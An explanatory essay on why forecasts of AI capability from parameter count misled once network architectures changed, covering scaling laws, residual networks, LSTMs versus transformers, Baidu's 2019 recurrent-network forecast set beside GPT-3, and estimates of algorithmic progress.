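# Why forecasts of AI capability from parameter count failed when architectures changed

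## What a forecast from parameter count assumes

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a language model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on a test of competition mathematics, if accuracy kept following the same trend as models grew. The largest model in the paper's comparison had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters.

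To forecast capability from parameter count, a forecaster plots the results of existing networks against their size, draws a line through the points, and reads off the size at which a capability should appear. Such lines fitted past results well and gave researchers and policymakers a number to plan with. But several were badly misleading once engineers changed the design of the networks or the way they ran them.

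### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the learned numbers in that calculation, and the parameter count, N, is how many there are. The architecture determines which operations the network performs, in what order, and how information passes between them. Engineers choose the architecture before training, and training then sets the parameters. Two networks with the same N can have quite different architectures.

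A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it repeatedly assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%, so lower is better. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017 in which every position in a text can draw directly on earlier positions.

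Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for transformers. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4N. With D training tokens the total is

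C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The largest model in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had 1.5 billion parameters, and the standard training schedule used about 131 billion tokens. That gives a training compute of 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (1.31 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The token count, D, includes repeats. The dataset held only about 23 billion tokens, so training on this schedule goes through it nearly six times.

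The rule holds for a dense network, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts network leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token, so N overstates the compute required.

Test-time compute is the compute a model uses when it runs after training. At about 2N operations per token, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write a 100-token answer. Writing 10,000 tokens of working first increases the compute about a hundredfold, and making fifty separate attempts multiplies that by fifty, with no change in the parameter count, N.

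### Two kinds of line

The first common form of extrapolation is a power law for the loss. For transformers with plenty of data, trained until they had nearly stopped improving, Kaplan and colleagues found

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling N cuts the loss by 5%. Halving the loss takes a network about 9,000 times larger. If both axes are logarithmic, the formula becomes a straight line. The exponent sets its slope and the offset its height.

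The other form is a straight line of test score against the logarithm of N, which produced the figure of 10³⁵. Its forecasts are very sensitive to the slope. In an invented example, a model with 10 billion parameters scores 10%, and each tenfold increase in size adds two points. A score of 40% then takes fifteen more tenfold increases, or 10²⁵ parameters. If each increase adds three points instead, ten are enough, and the forecast falls by a factor of 100,000 to 10²⁰.

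A straight-line forecast of test scores can also fail for a reason unrelated to architecture. Scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows: almost flat while the test is too hard, then steep, then flat again near the top. A line through the early, flat part will greatly overestimate the size a network needs to succeed, even if only the networks' size changes. Some of the error in a failed forecast may therefore come from the shape of the curve.

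Both forms hold four things fixed: the architecture, the data, the training method, and the way the finished model is run, for instance with a single attempt and no written working. The constants that Kaplan and colleagues report are specific to a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and the power law in N applies only while data are not the bottleneck.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect. When they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, at constant N, the loss changed by a few percent. But those networks were all transformers, so the result does not show that the first of these assumptions is unimportant. Even among transformers, the result depended on how parameters were counted. The models fell on one line only after the researchers left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

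### Offset and exponent

A new architecture can lower a scaling law's line without changing its slope (a change of offset) or make the line steeper (a change of exponent). The two can be hard to tell apart at small sizes. In the invented example below, the old design has an exponent of 0.07. One new design has the same exponent and a loss 10% lower at every size. The other has an exponent of 0.09 and starts with the same loss as the first new design at 10 million parameters.

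| Parameters | Loss, old design | Loss, lower offset | Loss, steeper exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 30 million | 2.78 | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 1.96 | 1.78 |
| 1 trillion | 1.34 | 1.21 | 0.96 |

A laboratory that tests both new designs at 10 and 30 million parameters sees a gap of at most 0.05 between them, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. A forecaster who has only the old line would predict that the loss reaches 1.34 at one trillion parameters. The design with the lower offset reaches that loss at about 220 billion, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 4.5, and this factor would be the same for any target. The design with the steeper exponent gets there at about 24 billion, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of about 40, and the error grows as the target loss gets lower.

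Studies disagree on whether real architectures change the exponent. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found that better models lowered the error but did not change the exponent. If that held everywhere, a forecaster could correct for a new architecture with one constant. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found otherwise when they compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that led language modelling before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. All of their networks had fewer than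 30 million parameters, so applying the result to modern models is itself an extrapolation.

### Measuring an improvement

To compare an architecture with a data set or a prompting trick, researchers need a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the compute-equivalent gain. They define it in four steps:

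1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the innovation.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the innovation.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the innovation would need to match that second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the innovation improves performance as much as five times the training compute would. The gain depends on the test used to measure it. Access to a calculator may help a great deal in arithmetic and not at all in translation. The gain can also depend on scale, which is why Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute. An innovation that changes only the offset of the scaling law gives a constant gain, while one that makes the exponent steeper gives a gain that rises with compute, so a multiplier measured in a small experiment can be far off at large scale.

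For performance itself, many later comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit estimates all three at once from the models' benchmark scores. Because the fit uses no information about compute, size or release date, the index is useful for checking forecasts from compute.

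The scale is arbitrary. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

The ECI compresses capability into one number, which Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledge is a simplification. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index notes that a specialised model can be very strong in its field and still get a low score. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the index also takes a model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as the level of thinking effort. The score therefore includes the effect of test-time compute, so a jump in the ECI could come from a bigger network, a better one, or the same one given more time to think.

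### Residual networks: same size, different plan

Image recognition is an unusually clear example of how much architecture can matter. By 2014, deeper networks, which have more layers of processing between image and answer, had been doing better, and adding layers looked like the way forward. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that adding layers stopped helping. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a plain 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one.

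Overfitting, where a network memorises its examples and then fails on new ones, could not explain why the 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one, because it did worse on the training images too. In principle, a 56-layer network can always match a 20-layer one by copying its 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their input along unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

Their remedy was the shortcut connection. In a plain network a group of layers takes an input x and must produce the whole output. In a residual network the group computes only a correction F(x), and the network adds the input back:

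y = F(x) + x.

The layers can now pass the input along unchanged just by pushing F(x) to zero, which training does easily. Adding the input to F(x) needs no parameters.

With shortcuts, the deeper network had the lower error instead of the higher one. Kaiming He and colleagues report a test error of 8.75% for 20 layers and 6.97% for 56. They show the networks without shortcuts only as curves, but *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) gives figures from a similar experiment. Going from 20 to 56 layers raised the error from 8.18% to 13.31% without shortcuts and lowered it from 7.37% to 5.89% with them. A gentler training setting reduced the 13.31% to 10.83%, so the training method caused part of the increase, but the deeper network without shortcuts was still worse than the shallower one.

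The same happened on ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered the residual network's from 27.88% to 25.03%. At each depth, the two designs had the same number of parameters and the same training data. A forecaster who had seen only the plain networks would have expected the larger residual network to do worse than the smaller one, when it did better.

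Comparisons between families of networks are less straightforward. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, whose 16-layer version has 138 million parameters. The 50-layer residual network has 25.5 million, according to *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, 2016), and the 152-layer one has 60.2 million, according to *Sequentially Aggregated Convolutional Networks* (2018). The error rates and operation counts below come from He and colleagues.

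| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 15.3 billion | 28.07% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 3.8 billion | 22.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 11.3 billion | 21.43% |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than VGG-16 with less than a fifth of the parameters, but the shortcuts don't account for all of this. About 103 million of VGG-16's parameters are in a single layer near the output that the residual networks don't have. The plain 34-layer network has neither that layer nor shortcuts, yet its error rate was within half a point of VGG-16's. The plain and residual networks also used batch normalisation, a training aid that VGG-16 lacked. The matched pairs of plain and residual networks are much better evidence for the effect of the shortcuts.

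Shortcut connections did not make parameter count a reliable guide either. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters had an error of 7.93%, while one with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters had an error of 6.43%. Both used the same kind of architecture. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" attributes the larger network's higher error to overfitting, because 50,000 training images were too few for a network of that size.

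### Architecture in the narrow and the wide sense

A shortcut connection changes the network's plan, which is its architecture in the narrow sense. Engineers can also change how they use a trained network without changing the network itself. They can have it write out its reasoning, let it make many attempts and pick the best, connect it to a search engine, or build a program that passes work between several copies. Architecture in the wide sense also includes these arrangements. From here on, "architecture" alone means the narrow sense.

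The wide sense matters because the changes it includes can have effects as large as those of a new design. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many benchmarks as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would, with no further training and about ten times the cost per answer. Having a second, trained model grade 100 candidate solutions and submit the best was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase on a mathematics test, at about 200 times the cost per answer. They based these estimates on other people's published experiments and do not place much confidence in any single estimate. Neither method changes the parameter count of the model that writes the answers.

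The line between architecture and training is not sharp. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its network can be an ordinary transformer, so its architecture need not be new in the narrow sense. It is new in the wide sense because the model runs differently. The model has also been trained differently, but that isn't a change of architecture in either sense.

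## From word counts to recurrence to attention

For decades, the standard language model was a table of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and a 5-gram model starts from a count of every five-word sequence in a large collection of text. It estimates the probability of the next word from the four words before it:

p(next word) = count of the five-word sequence / count of its first four words.

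Suppose "at the end of" occurs 1,000 times in the collection, and "the" follows it 600 times. The model then gives "the" a probability of 60%. A sequence that never occurred would get a probability of zero, so developers smooth the table by moving some probability to unseen sequences.

Every stored count is a parameter, and count tables need many. With a vocabulary of 800,000 words there are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible five-word sequences, and a collection of a billion words contains at most a billion of them. The table also treats each sequence separately, so seeing "the cat sat on the" many times adds nothing to the entry for "the dog sat on the".

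Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, compared count tables with recurrent networks on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has about 0.8 billion words and a vocabulary of 793,471. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss per word. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The first three rows below are earlier results from other groups.

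| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram counts | 1.76 billion | 67.6 |
| Counts that also cover sequences with gaps | 33 billion | 52.9 |
| Recurrent network combined with 9-gram features | 20 billion | 51.3 |
| LSTM, 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| Best LSTM | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |
| Best LSTM with a compact output layer | 0.29 billion | 39.8 |

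Between the two count tables, the number of parameters rises 19-fold and perplexity falls by about 15 points. A forecaster extrapolating from those two points would have estimated that a count table needs about 3 trillion parameters to reach a perplexity of 30 if perplexity falls linearly with the logarithm of size. If the loss follows a power law, the estimate is about 60 trillion. Two points from two different counting methods are a very weak basis for extrapolation, but both estimates are at least 3,000 times larger than the LSTM that reached that perplexity.

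Parameter count was a poor guide even among the LSTMs. In the best one, 820 million of the 1.04 billion parameters are in the final layer, which holds about a thousand numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Going from 512 to 2,048 units made the recurrent part of the network much larger and cut the perplexity by ten points, but barely changed the total parameter count. The compact version replaces most of the final layer with a small network that computes each word's numbers from its spelling. This version has about a third as many parameters as the 2,048-unit LSTM and a lower perplexity.

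Recurrence alone doesn't explain the improvement over count tables. An earlier recurrent network with 4.1 billion parameters had a perplexity of 68.3, slightly worse than the 5-gram table's. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that an LSTM beat a simpler recurrent network of similar size by about five points. A training technique mattered about as much. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, lowered the perplexity of an LSTM with 3.3 billion parameters from 37.9 to 32.2.

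### How an LSTM works

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. It carries a state, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, from each word to the next. In an LSTM the state has two parts, the cell c and the output h. For each new word, the network goes through five steps:

1. It converts the word into a list of numbers, x.
2. From x and the old h, it computes three gates, f, i and o, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. It also computes a list of candidate values, g.
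3. It updates the cell, entry by entry: new c = f × old c + i × g.
4. It computes the new output: new h = o × tanh(new c), where tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.
5. The final layer turns the new h into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

The network uses the same parameters at every word, and its gates control what stays in the cell. If an entry of the forget gate f stays at 0.99, about 61% of the old value is left after 50 words, compared with only about 0.5% if it stays at 0.9. Because training sets the parameters behind the gates, an LSTM can learn to keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. Simpler recurrent networks have no gates and lose information from earlier words much sooner.

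The state is still a bottleneck, because anything from earlier in the text that could help predict the next word has to fit into c and h. In the largest LSTM that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained, the state had 9,216 numbers in each of two layers, and its size would be the same after ten words or ten thousand.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of the earlier text an LSTM uses by altering that text at test time. Trained LSTMs predicted almost as well from the most recent 200 tokens or so as from the whole text. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back did not change the loss, but replacing them with random words raised it, so the state held a rough impression of which distant words had occurred but not of their order. Making the network larger improved its predictions without changing how far back it could usefully reach. The two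 training sets were small, at 0.9 and 2.1 million tokens, and an LSTM trained on far more text might reach further. But the result suggests that adding parameters would not have removed the bottleneck.

Recurrence also makes training slow. Step 2 needs the old h, so the network cannot process word 500 before it has finished word 499. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to neural networks, explains that a computer can prepare all the inputs x at once but has to calculate the states one after another. The backward calculation that works out how to adjust the parameters is also sequential. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available. Some newer recurrent designs avoid this.

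This is a serious handicap on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers use for training, because GPUs get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once. Developers can keep the chips busy by training on many texts in parallel, as Jozefowicz and colleagues did with 128 streams. But each additional text takes up memory, which limits how many can be processed together when the texts are long. Training compute doesn't reflect the order in which the operations have to happen, so two networks with the same compute can take very different amounts of time to train.

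### How attention works

Attention gives a transformer direct access to earlier positions, with no state in between. Researchers first added it to recurrent networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and built the transformer around attention alone.

At each position, an attention layer multiplies the numbers for that position by three learned tables to produce three lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the position contains, and the value is the information that other positions can draw on. To compute the output for one position, the layer compares that position's query with the key at the same position and at every earlier one. For each comparison, it multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the results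 to get a score. It then divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in the key, to keep the scores from becoming too large.

A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights: it raises e to each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions together, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the formula is

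output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

In an invented example, each key has four entries, and a query's scores against the keys at three positions are 6, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The output is therefore mostly the first position's value, whether that position is 2 or 2,000 tokens back.

The original transformer had eight sets of queries, keys and values in each attention layer, so one position could draw on several others for different purposes. Each attention layer was followed by an ordinary layer that processed every position separately, and both kinds had the shortcut connections of residual networks. A weighted sum does not depend on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues also added numbers encoding position to each input.

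During training, the whole text is available and no calculation within a layer depends on the result at another position in that layer, so the computer can process all positions at once. But the network could then copy the next token instead of predicting it. To prevent this, the developers set the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. A text of 1,000 tokens then provides about 1,000 predictions to learn from in a single pass through the layers. The trained model still has to generate new text one token at a time.

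Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so the number of operations grows with the square of the text's length, n. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes about n² × w operations, where w is the length of the list of numbers at each position, and that a recurrent layer takes about n × w². With a w of 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as many for a document of 5,000 tokens.

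The transformer had a clear advantage in translation from the start. On a standard English-to-German test, Google's recurrent system scored 24.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, after about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. A large transformer trained with the same compute scored 28.4. A smaller one scored 27.3 with a seventh of the compute, after twelve hours of training on eight GPUs. On English to French, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the Google system's 39.9, but the large one scored 41.8.

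### Baidu's forecast for recurrent networks

Two years after the transformer appeared, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu, published a detailed forecast for recurrent networks. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, they estimated the data, parameters and hardware that five applications of neural networks would need to reach ambitious accuracy targets. Two were language models, one predicting words and the other characters.

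Their formulas came from the 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, which did not include a transformer. The study trained LSTMs and a related design, the recurrent highway network, on between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark. Both designs gave an exponent of about 0.066, although they differ considerably inside.

For the word model, the 2019 paper puts the best existing loss at 3.37 nats per word, a nat being the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms. The target was 2.48. The researchers based it on the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how predictable English text is, so it was meant to lie near the limit for any model. The projection has three steps:

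1. **Data.** The loss falls as data^−0.066. It has to fall by a factor of 3.37 / 2.48 ≈ 1.36, and 1.36^(1/0.066) is about 100. The existing dataset had 768 million words, so the target needs about 77 billion.
2. **Parameters.** The best model size grows as data^0.68, and 100^0.68 ≈ 23. The existing models had roughly a billion parameters, so the target needs 23.8 billion.
3. **Time.** One training step for a model of that size takes 1,444 trillion operations. An accelerator similar to Nvidia's V100 chip, running at 80% of its top speed, would need 115 seconds for it. One pass through the data would take about 31,000 days, or 84 years.

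Because the exponent is so small, the projected amount of data depends heavily on the target loss. A target of 2.60 nats instead of 2.48 would have halved the projection.

The same method gave even larger numbers for the character model, which would need 971 times as much data and 456 times as many parameters to get from 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character. That means 3.4 trillion characters, 146 billion parameters and about 9,600 years per pass on one accelerator. The published exponent of 0.092 gives about 840 times as much data, not 971. A difference of 0.002 in the exponent, which could come from rounding, is enough to explain the gap.

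Hestness and colleagues worked out how a developer could shorten the word model's 84 years of training. Using a smaller kind of LSTM cut the ideal time to 2,707 days, but a more realistic model of the chip's memory raised it to 4,671. Splitting the training data among 512 groups of four accelerators, and the network's layers among the four in each group, reduced it to about a week per pass. The 2,048 accelerators would have spent most of their time waiting and run at 14.5% of their top speed.

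Memory was the other obstacle. The word model needed 272 gigabytes and the character model 1,703, while a large accelerator had 32. The three researchers therefore advised hardware makers to pay more attention to recurrent networks and to build chips with much more memory and larger caches (the small, fast memory on the chip itself). They acknowledged that chip design was instead favouring raw calculating speed.

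### The forecast beside GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Its training data was measured in tokens, which can be roughly converted to words or characters using the ratios Kaplan and colleagues report for their own web text, 1.4 tokens per word and 4.3 characters per token.

| | Word model (forecast) | Character model (forecast) | GPT-3 |
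|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | LSTM | Recurrent highway network | Transformer |
| Parameters | 23.8 billion | 146 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text, in words | 77 billion | – | about 214 billion |
| Training text, in characters | – | 3.4 trillion | about 1.3 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.4 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The compute figures for the forecasts are calculated from the projected times and the assumed speed of the accelerator, for a single pass through the data.

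The forecast was a good guide to the order of magnitude of future models. It estimated that language and translation might need between 20 and 200 billion parameters, when the largest language models in its comparison had about a billion. GPT-3 fell within that range a year later. The forecast was also right that developers would need far more text than the existing public datasets contained.

The close match in parameters is partly luck, however. GPT-3's size depended on how OpenAI divided its compute between parameters and data, and OpenAI followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to train very large models on relatively little text. A model 23 times larger goes with 100 times as much data in Baidu's formulas, but only about ten times as much in the formula Kaplan and colleagues give for avoiding overfitting. With the same compute and Baidu's proportions, OpenAI would have built a smaller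 model and trained it on more text.

Hestness and colleagues chose the wrong architecture, and some of the evidence against it was available at the time. They warned that nobody could easily predict which designs would matter, so they extrapolated from existing ones. But for translation, at least, the design they used was already out of date. Their paper describes recurrent networks with attention as the best translation systems and does not cite the transformer, which had beaten such systems in 2017.

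The forecast also overestimated how hard training would be. It stated that the language targets would require significant innovation beyond existing ways of dividing up the work. But OpenAI trained GPT-3, which was seven times larger than the projected word model, on V100 GPUs, the kind of chip the forecast had used as its reference. GPT-3 took about nine times as much compute as one pass of the word model, but its work could be spread over many chips more effectively. The character model would have needed twelve times as much compute as GPT-3, but not because of recurrence. A character model has to process about four times as many units of text as a token model, whatever its architecture, and the forecast also called for more text.

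The hardware advice was right that large models need a lot of memory, whether or not they are recurrent. GPT-3 was far too big for a single V100, so OpenAI divided the network among many chips, splitting it both between layers and within individual matrix multiplications. But the argument for larger caches depended on how recurrent networks use memory, so it became much weaker once language models stopped being recurrent.

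It is unknown whether GPT-3 reached the accuracy targets. Its developers left out the One Billion Word Benchmark because a large part of it was in the training data, so a good score could have come from memorisation. They did test GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of news text, without first training it on that collection. Its perplexity was 20.5, or 3.02 nats per word. That is much worse than the target of 2.48, but the comparison is not fair because the text and vocabulary differ. The 2017 study behind the forecast allowed only the 10,000 most frequent words, which makes prediction easier.

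The scaling laws for transformers allow an indirect check. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a large transformer falls with the number of training tokens, D, as

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

At 1.4 tokens per word, a loss of 2.48 nats per word is about 1.77 nats per token. According to the formula, a transformer would need about 130 billion tokens, or 94 billion words, to reach that loss, which is slightly more than Baidu's 77 billion words. The comparison is loose because the formula describes web pages, while Baidu's describes a benchmark with a smaller vocabulary. Still, it doesn't suggest that the forecast greatly overestimated the text needed.

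The steeper exponent, 0.095 instead of 0.066, may not be an effect of the transformer. In the 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, recurrent networks that predicted characters had an exponent of about 0.094. The unit of text can change the exponent as much as the switch to transformers appeared to, so we can't tell from 0.095 and 0.066 alone which design learns faster from more data.

### Where LSTMs fell behind

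Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared their losses at each position in the context at equal parameter counts. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the beginning but fell behind on later tokens, where the transformers kept improving as more of the preceding text became available.

We would expect this from how the two architectures work. Near the beginning of a text, there is little earlier text to carry, so a fixed state can hold most of what matters. Several hundred tokens later, the LSTM depends on what is left in its state, while the transformer can still draw on every earlier token directly. The result also fits the finding of Khandelwal and colleagues that LSTMs made little use of tokens more than about 200 back. The size of the transformer's advantage therefore depends on the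 length of the text as well as the scale of the networks.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested a recurrent version of the transformer, which applies the same parameters several times. It did slightly better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters and slightly worse than one with the same training compute. The ranking of the two designs therefore depends on whether they are compared by parameters or by compute.

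The comparison by position also suggests why Baidu's learning curves gave so little warning. The sentences in the One Billion Word Benchmark are shuffled, so each one is unrelated to the text before it. A model can use only the earlier words in the same sentence, and an LSTM's state works well over such short distances. Even a transformer's advantage on long texts would hardly have shown up on data like these.

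## How much of the progress came from architecture

As transformers replaced recurrent networks, developers also bought more compute, collected better text and improved their training methods. Researchers who try to separate these causes disagree about whether the transformer changed the exponent of the scaling law or only its offset, and whether better data mattered more than any design change.

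Much of the debate is about how to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which a given number of parameters and tokens counts for more each year. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, although no two models in the data differ by that much.

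The same data gave a much smaller figure for the transformer, a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. But the calculation assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so it treated the gain as a change of offset by definition. A version of the formula that let the exponents change over time predicted unseen results about as well. The historical record therefore can't settle the question. Larger models, newer designs and better data arrived together, and separating their effects takes an experiment.

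### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs from scratch on the same web text. Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their largest LSTM about 20 million, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 GPUs. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each level of training compute and fitted

L − 1.9 = A / C^α.

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never completely predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer.

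The gain grows because these two exponents differ. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it is proportional to C^0.39 and increases about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The measured gain was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a lower loss, which took the transformer roughly 30 times as much compute to reach. All of these models were weak. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 0.5%.

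Later changes to the transformer, by contrast, barely affected its scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components, including the way it encodes word order. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and it needed 1.33 times as much compute. When they tested the four changes one at a time and multiplied the compute savings, they got a factor of 3.55. An old component may work worse in a new design than in its original one, so testing changes one at a time can exaggerate their value.

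They then extended the fitted lines to the compute of leading models in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360×. The switch to an early transformer accounts for 352× and a better balance between parameters and data for 3.7×, which leaves about 2.6× for everything else.

These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version had gains of 6.3× and 26× in the experiments, and totals of 6,930× for 2023 and more than 20,000× for 2025. An often-cited essay in Epoch AI's newsletter discusses those older numbers.

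The essay also objects to the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much the result depends on it by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×, but the transformer and the rebalancing together accounted for most of it in every case.

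The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer, while the largest one that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained had two. Gundlach and colleagues did try two layers and got worse results at every size, but their networks were about a hundredth as large. During training, the error signal reached back only 32 tokens, which limits what an LSTM can learn to remember. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, which favors LSTMs because they do relatively well near the beginning of a text. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

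If the exponents do differ, the yearly rate of progress in the 2024 study has to be interpreted differently. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, and that nobody improved the algorithms in between. A study that assumes a constant advantage would still find a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, although developers had only bought more compute.

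The measured rate of progress also depends on the design researchers use as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts layers with a constant efficiency gain of about 2× over ordinary transformers. In a series of ever larger transformers with these layers, the gain over LSTMs grows exponentially for as long as compute does. But the gain over ordinary transformers stays at about 2×, so the rate of progress measured against them is zero.

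Ho and colleagues estimated in their 2025 work on the ECI that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A forecaster who applies such a high rate to today's transformers assumes that it came from a steady supply of new ideas. If a large part of it came from one change of architecture in 2017, the rate may be a poor guide to how much the next transformer will improve on the current one.

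### Evidence that exponents stay the same

The 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. Besides the recurrent language models, they compared two speech-recognition systems, one of which used attention on top of its LSTM layers. The exponent was 0.299 for both, to within 1%. Switching the training algorithm of a character model from plain gradient descent to Adam lowered the loss by about 5% but barely changed the exponent, from 0.094 to 0.095. The exponent varied much more between tasks, from about 0.07 for predicting words to 0.13 for translation and 0.31 for classifying images.

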